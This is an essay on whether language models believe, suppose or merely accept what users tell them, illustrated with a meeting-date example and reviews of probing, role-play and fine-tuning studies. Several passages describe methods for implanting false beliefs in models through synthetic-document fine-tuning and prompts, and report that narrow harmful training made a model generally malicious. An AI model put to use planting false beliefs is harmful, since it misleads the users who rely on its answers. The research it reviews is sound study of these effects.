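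A model could lean so heavily towards one number that this description no longer fits. Suppose that after "Done" it would answer 7 in 999 of 1,000 reruns and, in separate branches, would answer that its number was odd, more than 5 and one less than 8. Shkolnikov would reply that each question changes the model's state before it answers, so a later answer doesn't by itself show an earlier choice. That is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but a friend who had picked a number would also answer only after hearing the question. If every line of questioning from the same point leads to 7, something at that point already has most of the effects that having picked 7 would have. By Lewis's standard, we could then say the model had settled on 7.

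Most of the models that researchers have tested fell far short of this. But when Shkolnikov let the software draw a choice and put it into the text, the models stuck to it in about 99% of continuations. So if the user's model says "3", it will very probably keep saying that its number was 3. It may then have a belief about the game that is as stable as its belief about her allergy, but the belief will be false, since the model had no number when it said "Done".

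## Told to suppose something: belief, judgement, supposition or acceptance

A model that keeps giving the same answer may still not believe it. People often rely on a claim for a while without believing it, for instance when they plan for the worst, and a user can ask a model to do the same. Say the user with the peanut allergy wants help with a trip to a meeting. She could mention the day in any of these ways:

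- "My meeting is on Thursday."
- "Suppose the meeting is on Thursday."
- "Play someone who thinks the meeting is on Thursday."

Her choice makes little difference at first. If she asks when to travel, the model will suggest Wednesday evening, whether it answers in its own voice or in character. Then she writes, "That's the end of the exercise. What day is my meeting?"

| What she said at first | Expected answer | What the model seems to have done |
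|---|---|---|
| "My meeting is on Thursday" | "Thursday" | Believed it |
| "Suppose the meeting is on Thursday" | "You haven't told me" | Supposed it |
| "Play someone who thinks the meeting is on Thursday" | "You haven't told me" | Pretended to believe it |

These answers are an illustration, not experimental results. They are what a competent assistant ought to say.

Other classifications of the first row predict different answers. If her plain statement had only made the model suppose that the meeting was on Thursday, ending the exercise would have ended that supposition too. If the model had accepted the claim only for planning the journey, it would use Thursday to pick a train but hesitate to put the date in a contract. If reading her message had produced only a judgement, which is over as soon as it happens, the model would have to judge the day again from the transcript.

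The first row is a weak test because she never started a supposition that she could later end. A better test would put a fact and a supposition in the same conversation. She says that her meeting is on Tuesday, asks the model to suppose that it is on Thursday, and works out with its help whether she would need a hotel. Then she writes, "Back to reality. What day is my meeting?" The transcript now contains both days, and Thursday is the more recent. If the model says Tuesday, it has treated the two sentences differently and retained something about Tuesday while reasoning only about Thursday.

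### What each category requires

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, one common view is that a state that isn't governed by a norm of truth is not a belief. Believers don't have to aim at the truth deliberately, though. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that many beliefs come from processes such as perception, which involve no goals or intentions. So if a model takes up "My meeting is on Tuesday" without deciding to, that doesn't count against its believing it, any more than it would for someone who sees that it is raining.

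A supposition can be false without anyone having made a mistake. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician begins by supposing that there is one. When this leads to a contradiction, she discharges the supposition: she stops relying on it and keeps only what she has learned from it. If she takes a break halfway through the proof, the supposition is still in force when she returns, so a state can persist unused without being a belief.

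Acceptance is harder to define, because philosophers use the word for different things. L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), defines belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true when one considers the matter. To accept a claim is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise, whatever one feels. A defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent and build her case on it, though she can't help feeling that he did it. If Cohen is right, a model that feels nothing has no beliefs, however it handles the user's meeting. It may not accept anything either, since it may not adopt policies.

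In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that people accept things in response to practical pressures. A woman planning building work might take the highest estimate for granted so that she doesn't run out of money, yet bet a friend that the work will cost less. She accepts the high figure when planning but not when betting, though her belief about the likely cost is the same in both cases. Bratman says that, in a given context, a person can accept things she doesn't believe and not accept things she does, and that such acceptance is neither mere supposition nor mere pretence. The woman will sign contracts on the basis of the high figure, which nobody does on the basis of a mere supposition.

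Robert Stalnaker uses "acceptance" more broadly. For him, to accept a claim is to treat it as true in some way, and believing and supposing are both ways of doing this. He also describes acceptance for the purposes of a conversation. If a host says that the stew is his grandmother's recipe, a guest who saw the stew packet in the bin may go along with it and ask where his grandmother grew up. The claim becomes part of what they both take for granted while they talk, although the guest doesn't believe it.

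Julia Staffel describes transitional attitudes, which people have in the middle of reasoning. A detective halfway through a file of witness statements may lean towards thinking the gardener did it. The statements she has read support this, so she isn't merely supposing it, but she hasn't reached a conclusion and wouldn't arrest him yet. A model's written reasoning may contain similar provisional steps on the way to its answer. For example, the model might write that a meeting seems to be on Thursday, then notice that the invitation gives the 13th, which is a Friday.

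| State | Answerable to evidence? | Voluntary? | Can one discharge it? | Does it guide action outside the exercise? | Does it persist unused? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Yes | Not directly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judgement | Yes | Not directly | No, it is over at once | Only through a belief that it leaves behind | No |
| Supposition | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until discharged |
| Acceptance (Cohen, Bratman) | Partly, but also to practical needs | Yes | Yes, by giving up the policy | Where the policy applies | Yes |
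| Transitional attitude | Yes, to the evidence considered so far | Not directly | It gives way to a conclusion | Not normally | While the reasoning is paused |

Most of these tests distinguish Tuesday from Thursday. If the user pastes in an invitation for Friday, the model should change its mind about Tuesday, or at least ask her about it, but it can go on supposing Thursday. If she interrupts the exercise to ask it to book her real train, it should book for Tuesday. When the exercise ends, it should drop Thursday and keep Tuesday. A model that does all this treats Tuesday much as a person treats a belief.

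It may still accept Tuesday only for the purposes of the conversation, as the guest accepts the story about the stew. To find out, we need a case where the model has reason to doubt what the user says. For example, she might write that her meeting is on "Thursday 13 March 2026", a date that falls on a Friday. If the model goes along with Thursday in its replies, but writes in its hidden reasoning that she must mean Friday and books Friday, it has accepted Thursday without believing it. When the model has no such doubts and uses the same day in its replies, its reasoning and its bookings, it has no separate belief about the day that differs from what it accepts.

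### Two meanings of "context"

In Bratman's phrase "acceptance in a context", a context is a practical situation, such as drawing up a budget or making a bet, and one person moves in and out of many of these in a day. He did not have context windows in mind, which did not exist when he gave a talk on "context-relative acceptance" at an AI symposium in March 1989. A model relies on the user's meeting date only while the date is in its context window, but that alone does not show that it accepts the date in Bratman's sense rather than believing it.

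Bratman starts from agents with limited resources who need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Such agents make partial plans, fill in the details as they go, and rule out options that clash with what they have settled. It can be sensible for them to take a figure as fixed for one plan and leave it open elsewhere. This makes sense only if the same person could have used the figure in both situations. The woman with the builders, for example, remembers the high estimate when she makes her bet but chooses not to rely on it.

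In another user's conversation, the model doesn't have this user's meeting date, so it isn't deciding against relying on it. (Whether one believer takes part in both conversations is a separate question, which matters more when they contain opposite views.) A single conversation is a better place to look for Bratman's kind of acceptance, because the model has the same text throughout but its task changes. A model that relies on the Tuesday date for every task doesn't resemble the woman with the builders. It would resemble her if it assumed a two-hour delay when planning the user's connections but gave the official arrival time when the user asked when the train gets in.

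### Is everything in a conversation a supposition?

Probability makes the difference between learning and supposing more precise. Suppose a colleague gives a probability of 0.2 to the user's needing a hotel, and 0.9 if her meeting is on Thursday. In symbols,

P(hotel) = 0.2 and P(hotel | Thursday) = 0.9.

If the colleague learns that it is on Thursday, his probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and stays there. If he only supposes it, he reasons with 0.9 for a while, but his own probability is still 0.2.

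A user's message changes the text from which a language model computes next-token probabilities, but not the model's weights. A sceptic could say that the model therefore never learns anything in a conversation. On this view, it only works out what would follow from the text, as the colleague does when he supposes something, and all its suppositions are discharged together when the conversation ends.

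This conflates the model's probabilities, which are about tokens, with the colleague's, which are about the hotel. The model conditions its token probabilities on "My meeting is on Tuesday" and "Suppose it is on Thursday" in the same way, but the two sentences should have very different effects on how it answers questions about the meeting. Whether we should class something as a supposition depends on those effects.

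The end of the conversation doesn't discharge anything either. Someone who discharges a supposition carries on reasoning without it, but when a conversation ends, no reasoning carries on. If the user reopens the conversation a week later, the model will again say that her meeting is on Tuesday, and it won't go back to supposing Thursday, because the reopened conversation includes both what she told it and the fact that she ended the exercise.

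Still, the sceptic's argument shows how much the model must have learned in training. The attention mechanism doesn't by itself separate what follows the word "suppose" from the rest of the text. If a model keeps suppositions apart from facts, it does so because its weights make it treat those words differently.

### How models respond to "suppose"

Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested wordings similar to the three about the meeting. They took 3,462 facts, made up a false alternative for each, and worded the false claim in 19 ways. For the capital of France, these included "The capital of France is London", "Suppose London is the capital of France" and "My brother believes the capital of France is London". After each wording, they asked in separate questions whether Paris was the capital and whether London was. A model counted as following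 the text only if it answered no for Paris and yes for London. They used only facts the model had got right without the false claim.

On average across 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion weights, suppositions ranked significantly higher than chance in how often the models followed them, and reports of someone else's belief ranked significantly lower. The ranking of plain statements did not differ significantly from chance.

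The models therefore respond to the wording, and mostly in a sensible way. A brother's opinion is weak evidence that London is the capital of France, but someone who has agreed to suppose that it is should say yes when asked, so the high ranking of suppositions doesn't show that the models took them for facts. Du and colleagues asked their questions while the supposition was still in force, so we can't tell from their results whether the models would have answered "Paris" again afterwards. They also used claims that contradicted what the models had learned in training, whereas a model's only information about the user's meeting is what she tells it.

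Models also recognize that someone can say a sentence without vouching for it. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it is absurd to assert, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. It isn't absurd to suppose it, or to read the first half aloud from a worksheet and add the second half oneself. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked 12 models whether such sentences made sense when a speaker asserted them and when she read them out in class. The models answered "yes" more often when she was reading aloud, by 53 percentage points when they reasoned first and by 40 when they didn't. For an ordinary sentence, the increases were only 6 and 15 points.

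A model could make these judgements about Robin without keeping track of its own commitments. The models may also have been recalling philosophy, since Qwen models and Claude Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

### Fiction and nonsense inside the network

A model might answer correctly after a supposition ends even if it represented the supposed claim in the same way as a fact during the supposition. Researchers look for a difference inside the network using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activity to tell, for example, true statements from false ones.

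In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) use a method they call P-StaT and an idea of stability taken from Leitgeb. They gave 16 open models statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some statements were true, some were false, some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", and some used names invented in the researchers' source, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

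They first trained a probe to separate the true statements from everything else. Then they retrained it with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled as true, and counted how many of the true statements it no longer classed as true. In a second test, they asked the models directly whether each true statement was true, false or neither, with and without 100 invented or fictional statements before the question. The table gives the share of true statements that were no longer classed as true.

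| Subject | Probe, invented | Probe, fictional | Direct question, invented | Direct question, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% | 36.3% | 26.1% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Words | 32.7% | 4.1% | 21.4% | 18.4% |

The invented statements did more damage than the fictional ones in every row. In the probe test, the researchers redrew the line between true and not true without changing the models, so the result shows where that line can go. Moving familiar fiction across the line reclassifies few real truths because the models' internal activity separates it well from fact, whereas invented statements lie much closer to the facts.

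A supposition about the user's meeting is more like a claim about Norminsk than one about Bikini Bottom, because the model has never come across her meeting. Only the word "suppose" could mark the claim as something other than fact. These results suggest that models recognize familiar fiction as fiction, but they don't suggest that models could do the same for something a user has just made up.

The models' answers to the direct questions look less stable than the table suggests, because the models had called only about 61% of the city statements true to begin with. Of those, the invented statements overturned 59% and the fictional ones 43%. The location of Norminsk has no bearing on whether Surat is in India, so if the models had firm beliefs about cities like Surat, a hundred irrelevant sentences shouldn't have changed most of them. But these were small models, with at most about 14 billion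 weights, and some had no training as chatbots, so part of the change may come from trouble with the multiple-choice format.

### Truth that changes sides

The probes in P-StaT classify single statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a model through whole conversations. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and with yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" For each question they gave the model the right answer and the wrong one in turn, and recorded its activity as it processed the word "Yes" or "No". From this they found a direction in the activity that separated right answers from wrong ones. They then summed up how well it did so with a margin:

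margin = the sum, over all questions, of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer).

A positive margin means that right answers score higher, and a negative one means that the two have changed places.

The researchers first had the model play a game in which the user announced that it was opposite day. After the model gave a couple of reversed answers, the margin on new questions turned negative. The direction had apparently tracked the appropriate answer, which is normally the true one. So they looked for a new direction that picked out true answers both in normal conversation and on opposite day.

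Even this one flipped in longer conversations. The researchers replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and another in which it talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. General science questions kept a positive margin throughout, but questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", went negative. Philosophers might dispute the right answer to the qualia question, which is partly why the researchers added the chakra conversation. The margin also flipped when Gemma wrote its own side of the conversation. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticized what it had said, the margin moved part of the way back.

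Two further results are directly relevant to the user's three sentences. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as Gemma took each side. But the margin hardly changed after Gemma wrote a science-fiction story, at the user's request, about a civilization inside the sun. The network seems to handle claims it tells as a story quite differently from claims it makes in its own voice, even if the user has led it to make the latter.

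Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing roles rather than changing its beliefs. The scripted argument supports them, since a view that changes with each turn to speak isn't a belief. But it is weaker evidence that the model lacks beliefs about subjects that aren't under debate, where the margin was fairly steady. The researchers also tried only a few conversations, and they measured activity after the answer was already in place, so they can't say whether this activity would have influenced what the model said.

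### The objection that it is all role-play

Murray Shanahan, a co-author of that study, has long argued that we should understand chatbots as playing roles. The role-play objection goes further and holds that the model never believes what the user tells it. On this view, a network trained to continue all sorts of text can produce a physician, a villain or a conspiracy theorist, and the helpful assistant is one more character. Everything the model says, including "Your meeting is on Tuesday", is therefore spoken in character, as it would be after the third sentence, "Play someone who thinks the meeting is on Thursday".

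One reply is that the assistant can itself play a role and then stop, so any account of its behaviour must distinguish what it takes to be true from what it pretends for the user's sake. This doesn't answer the objection, because the same distinction applies to fictional characters, who have no actual beliefs. In the play, Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer and only pretends to be mad.

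An actor playing Hamlet has his own view, that he is in a theatre and the sword is blunt, and he acts on it. If someone shouts "Fire!", he leaves. In the case of the user's meeting, it is hard to find a second view behind the assistant's. The assistant acts on the view it already has when it selects the train and spends her money. Similarly, someone who "plays" a waiter by taking real orders, bringing real food and keeping peanuts away from a customer who can't eat them is a waiter, even if he says he is only playing one.

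Beckmann and Butlin reply that some of a model's characters are too stable to count as passing performances. They draw on work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' activity. In each model, the activity varied mainly along a range from roles close to the usual assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles like ghost and demon. During a long conversation about its own experience, one model drifted away from the assistant end of this range and began to say that it was conscious. It no longer said this when the researchers stopped its activity from drifting. Beckmann and Butlin think the assistant is a state that the model tends to settle into and leaves only under pressure. The model can play other roles while remaining in that state. They report that an assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that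 researchers have pushed more deeply into being Voldemort does not.

There is also evidence that a model keeps another view while playing a prompted role. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters, including Darwin, and tested claims that people of the period accepted but we now reject, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". When the model was only told to be the character, it always gave the character's identity as its own, but a probe still grouped most of these claims with falsehoods. They then trained the model lightly on 300 in-character answers for each character. When they had it state one of these claims and asked if it was sure, it stood by the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for period beliefs that are still true. It often retracted the claim while staying in character.

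This seems to conflict with the swings that Lampinen and colleagues found, which Beckmann and Butlin read as a sign that what a model represents as true depends on its current character. The most likely explanation is that the chakra conversation had repeatedly made the claims being tested, whereas nobody had spent several turns persuading "Darwin" about the aether before testing him. If so, a bare instruction to pretend that the meeting is on Thursday would probably not change the model's view of when the meeting is, but an hour of talking as though it were on Thursday might.

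Other researchers set aside what is inside the model and ask whether crediting it with beliefs helps to predict its behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models lie, first establishes what a model believes by checking that its answers to related questions agree. Larger models passed these checks more often. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that crediting highly capable models with beliefs predicts their behaviour well, but that early models were too incoherent for this to be much use. The paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept every such result and still deny that the models believe anything. But a sceptic who accepted these results could no longer say that a model's answers change as easily as an actor's roles.

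Sturgeon and colleagues found much deeper effects when they trained the model more heavily. After training designed to instil a character, Llama stood by 62.3% of the character's outdated claims, and those claims shifted somewhat towards the truths on the probe. Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, which can make a model generally malicious, shifted false claims about historical atrocities more than twice as far. The model stood by 56% of the false claims in that test and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Telling the model that the exercise was over would probably not undo these effects.

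## A fact trained into the weights

Training changes a model's weights, so what the model learns is available in every later conversation. Suppose a customer tells a supermarket's recipe assistant that, according to the label, the supermarket's own chilli oil contains peanuts. The assistant can use this information for the rest of that conversation, but it can't warn the next customer. The supermarket could instead fine-tune the assistant, which means training the model further on new texts. If that worked, the assistant could warn every customer without needing to be told about the peanuts in each conversation.

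A fact in the weights lasts across conversations, so it seems a better candidate for a standing belief than a fact in a chat. But a 1990 argument suggests that weights are the wrong sort of thing to be beliefs.

### Sixteen propositions in one small network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that if human memory works like certain neural networks, beliefs do not exist. They start from the common-sense idea that beliefs are separate items, which we can gain or lose one at a time. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

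Beliefs also have their effects separately. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one did.

To show how a memory could lack such separate items, Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They encoded each of 16 propositions as a string of ones and zeros, with the first half standing for an animal and the second half for a feature. Then they adjusted the weights until the output was above 0.9 for the ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", and below 0.1 for the six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network's output was also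 correct for two propositions it hadn't been trained on, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

No part of this network stands for the proposition that dogs have fur. Each answer depends on many weights, and those weights also contribute to answers about other propositions. When the researchers trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", its weights differed from the first network's in many places, and no single place held the added proposition.

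A pattern of activity in the network seems a poor candidate for a standing belief. When the network processes "Dogs have fur", its hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, a pattern specific to that proposition. The pattern exists only while the network processes that input, and the network can have only one pattern at a time. By contrast, most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things they rarely think about.

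The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the disposition concerning dogs' fur contributed to an answer while the one concerning fish's fins did not. The activity is too brief to be a belief, and the weights do not encode each belief separately. Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that human memory works this way, only that people would have no beliefs if it did.

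### Clark and Smolensky

According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?*, the philosopher Andy Clark replied that we can tell which belief caused an action without finding a separate part of the brain for each belief. We only have to ask what the person would have done without it. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He wouldn't have rung if he hadn't believed there had been a crash, but he would have rung even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. So the first belief caused the call and the second didn't, however his brain stores them.

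Stich objects that this test fails when someone has two ways to reach the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and still concluded that the butler was lying. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part.

This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't arise only for beliefs. Mains power keeps a hospital lamp lit, even though a generator would keep it lit in a power cut. We can settle that case by tracing the wires. Stich worries that we can't do the same for a network whose weights all work together, because it has no separate pathways to trace.

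Paul Smolensky, whose account of neural networks Ramsey and colleagues draw on, thought such networks would change older theories of memory less drastically. He compared the change to the shift from classical to quantum mechanics, after which classical mechanics still described large objects very well. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary on Smolensky's work, suggested that the consequences might be much more revolutionary. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with caloric, the fluid that physicists once took heat to be and later decided didn't exist.

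*Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* points out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday view of tables and chairs either, and it doesn't follow that there are none. The same seems true of beliefs, if Lewis is right about what they are. Separateness is one part of the role common sense gives beliefs. A network that lacks it fits the role less well, but might still fit well enough to have beliefs.

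### From four hidden units to a transformer

The point about brief activity mostly fails for facts told in a conversation, because a transformer can still use its earlier patterns of activity. The server keeps them in the KV cache or rebuilds them from the text.

Facts in a conversation are also separate, roughly as common sense requires. If a model had read Clouseau's evidence in a transcript, an experimenter could delete the sentence about the hotel, run the model again and see whether it still accused the butler. She could also leave the transcript intact and stop later tokens from attending to one sentence of the evidence. That comes close to tracing how the sentence contributed to the accusation, though attention may have already spread its content to other tokens.

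Some early critics of Ramsey and colleagues objected that their network was a poor model of memory, because we can just tell Henry where the keys are, whereas the network would need retraining. A transformer can learn where the keys are from one sentence, but it does so through the conversation, not through its weights. The older argument still has some force for facts trained into the weights. Fine-tuning the supermarket's assistant on the chilli oil would adjust weights that are also used for many other facts.

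Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used probes to test models' internal activity against the four requirements that Herrmann and Levinstein had proposed. In large models, the activity for true statements was clearly distinguishable from the activity for false ones, and pushing it along the direction that separates them reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. These results suggest that modern networks contain something we can interpret and that affects behaviour, which is more than Ramsey and colleagues found in theirs. But the same direction marks many different statements as true, so it isn't a separate state for each belief, and it doesn't show where the model keeps the fact about kangaroos when nobody has asked about them.

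### Cakes baked at 450 degrees

Researchers can test how closely a trained-in fact resembles a belief by implanting a false one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were plausible technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The rest were invented news events, set before or after the model's training cutoff.

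For each claim they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, and then tried three ways of getting the model to believe it:

- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the one that worked best.
- Editing. A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights directly, one short statement at a time.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning. They trained the model on 40,000 generated documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

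They then ran three sets of tests. The first measured how widely the model used the claim. For example, a model given the false claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and document training both did well, except that models often failed to act on the absurd claims in practical tasks. Editing did badly because it often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim without the rest, roughly as Ramsey and colleagues would have predicted for an attempt to change one belief in weights that store many beliefs together.

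The second set challenged the claim. The researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often stopped asserting the claim. Models trained on documents mostly kept asserting it, and sometimes argued that the opposing model should accept it. Asking a trained model to reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

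Training instilled the absurd claims much less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's term "in-between" suits this model well.

For the third set, the researchers trained a probe on general knowledge to tell true statements from false ones. After either prompting or document training, it classed most of the claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false. The researchers then ran a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 true and 20 false claims. They trained probes to separate the implanted falsehoods from the truths, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods, but among those implanted by document training, they missed all the invented news from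 after the end of the training data and three of the five earlier items.

The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features associated with hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions. But the probe also responded to how normal a text seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. The difference may therefore come from the documents' style rather than from doubt.

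Slocum and colleagues conclude that prompting doesn't produce genuine belief. That is reasonable for the claims they tested, but most of those contradicted what the model had learned in training. A customer who says that the chilli oil contains peanuts contradicts nothing the assistant has learned, so it has no older view to return to. The tests under pressure can also be read in two ways. If someone tells a guest that his host's story about the stew was false, the guest should have doubts, because he knows where he got the story. A model that keeps an implanted falsehood after being told that someone planted it has a firm state, but that firmness may be a sign of a fixed idea rather than of belief. In the model's defence, people also often forget where they learned something, and can't easily tell which of their beliefs such a warning applies to.

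In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effects of document training without training a new model for every fact. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about false facts, always stating the relevant fact in a special slot in the prompt. Then they put new facts in the slot. The share of answers that acted on the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

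The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the models still gave them up under pressure more easily than models trained on one particular fact gave up theirs. But the researchers also found that words such as "false" and "wrong" were often prominent in the original model's inner activity when it read a false fact in the slot, and rarely prominent in the trained model's. How a model treats a fact in its context therefore depends a lot on what training has taught it to do with text in that position, so the two kinds of state don't differ only in whether the fact is in the weights or the context.

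The 9% also depends on how Sutradhar and Roger scored answers. They counted an answer as a failure if the model mentioned where it got the fact, which the original model nearly always did when it went along with one. That made sense for their purpose, since they wanted a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge. But a friend who says "I left out the peanuts because you told me you were allergic" believes you're allergic as much as a friend who doesn't say how they know.

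### Which oils contain peanuts?

Suppose the supermarket trains its assistant on the sentence "Our chilli oil contains peanuts" and a few variations of it. A customer who asks what is in the chilli oil would probably get the right answer. But if another customer asks which of the supermarket's oils contain peanuts, the assistant might not mention the chilli oil.

Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on statements like "B's mother is A" couldn't answer "Who is A's son?" Their data also included invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of the film *A Journey Through Time*. A model trained on sentences that put the name before the description couldn't supply the name when given the description.

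*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting the same information in its context window. On the celebrity questions, the fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always picked names it had seen in the answer position during training. With the whole dataset in its context window, the model got nearly everything right.

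They also wrote new facts with nonsense words, so that the model couldn't have seen them before. The model had to work out from "femp are more dangerous than glon" whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. It also had to work out that all troff are yomp, given that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon. It did better on both tasks with the facts in context than after fine-tuning on them, though the gap on the reversals was smaller than with the celebrities.

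The gap also narrowed when the facts were related. For one test, the researchers took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with nonsense and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, possibly because the model could use other facts to infer them. If it has learned that eagles have wings, for instance, it has another way to get from "birds include eagles" to "eagles are a type of bird". Putting the facts in context still worked better overall, but neither method did well on categories for which the articles stated only one fact.

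Lampinen and colleagues then improved the training by having a model read the data in its context window and write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the training texts. Fine-tuning on the larger set nearly matched learning from context on the celebrity questions and beat it in some of the other tests.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared the two methods on formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules. Fine-tuning did better on new strings like those in the examples, and the two methods did equally well on strings of a different kind. In-context learning also depended more on which tokens made up the strings, even when the rules stayed the same. So learning from context isn't better at everything. But drawing conclusions from a stated fact matters more for the chilli oil example, and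 that is quite different from learning a grammar from examples.

A fact trained into a model as an isolated sentence often has poorer connections to other beliefs than a state that ends with the conversation, but this isn't true of trained-in facts in general. The model that learned about cakes from 40,000 documents applied this knowledge to bakery budgets, and Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason why it generalized better than a model trained on paraphrases. Ordinary training presents most well-known facts in many forms. Texts about Paris, for example, describe it as the capital, the seat of government and the place where the president lives.

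| | Told in a chat | Trained in with a few wordings | Trained in with many varied documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it outlast the conversation? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does it support further conclusions? | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| How much text does it take? | One sentence | A few examples | Thousands of documents |
| Can one remove it by itself? | Yes, by deleting the sentence | Not easily | Not easily |

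A fact in the context window has rich connections to other facts because the network uses everything it learned in training to work out, when a question comes up, how the fact bears on it. A fact trained into the weights has many of these connections only if the training texts spelled them out. The brief state therefore depends on the lasting ones for its rich connections. The assistant can conclude from the customer's remark that her satay needs a different oil only because it already learned about satay, oil and allergies in training.

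### What stays the same from one conversation to the next

If the weights hold beliefs, a model's answers should form a pattern that doesn't depend on a particular conversation. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* looks for such a pattern in nine models. It gives each model 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the villain in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments with unknown results. For every case it asks 16 separate questions, some about how likely something is and others about what to decide.

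Some of the decisions are the same problem in different words. A model might have to recommend a test if the chance of disease is above one in three. Or it might hear that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if he isn't. If p is the chance that he is ill, the bet is worth taking when

2p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/3.

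All three versions therefore call for the same choice. The study represents a model's belief about each case as one number between 0 and 1, estimates that number from some of the model's answers, and uses it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the method usually ordered two cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These models also treated the three versions of a decision nearly alike, while weaker models were more reluctant to act when the choice was a bet.

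To separate the model from the conversation, the study had two models reason about the same case five times and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Answers given after one piece of reasoning still helped predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than answers given after the same reasoning as the decision.

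So something in the weights does carry over between conversations. In these cases it is a way of judging patients like this one, which leads the model to similar beliefs when it reads his details. It isn't a belief about the patient, because the model had no information about him before it read those details.

Facts that nearly everyone accepts are a better test of what the weights hold. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five such facts: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution happened, that people landed on the Moon and that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain. They define a core belief as one that many others depend on, so that people tend to keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. The models' opponent appealed to friendship and trust, exploited earlier concessions, or argued that a model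 only repeats its training data and so can't know anything. It offered no evidence about the Earth or the Moon.

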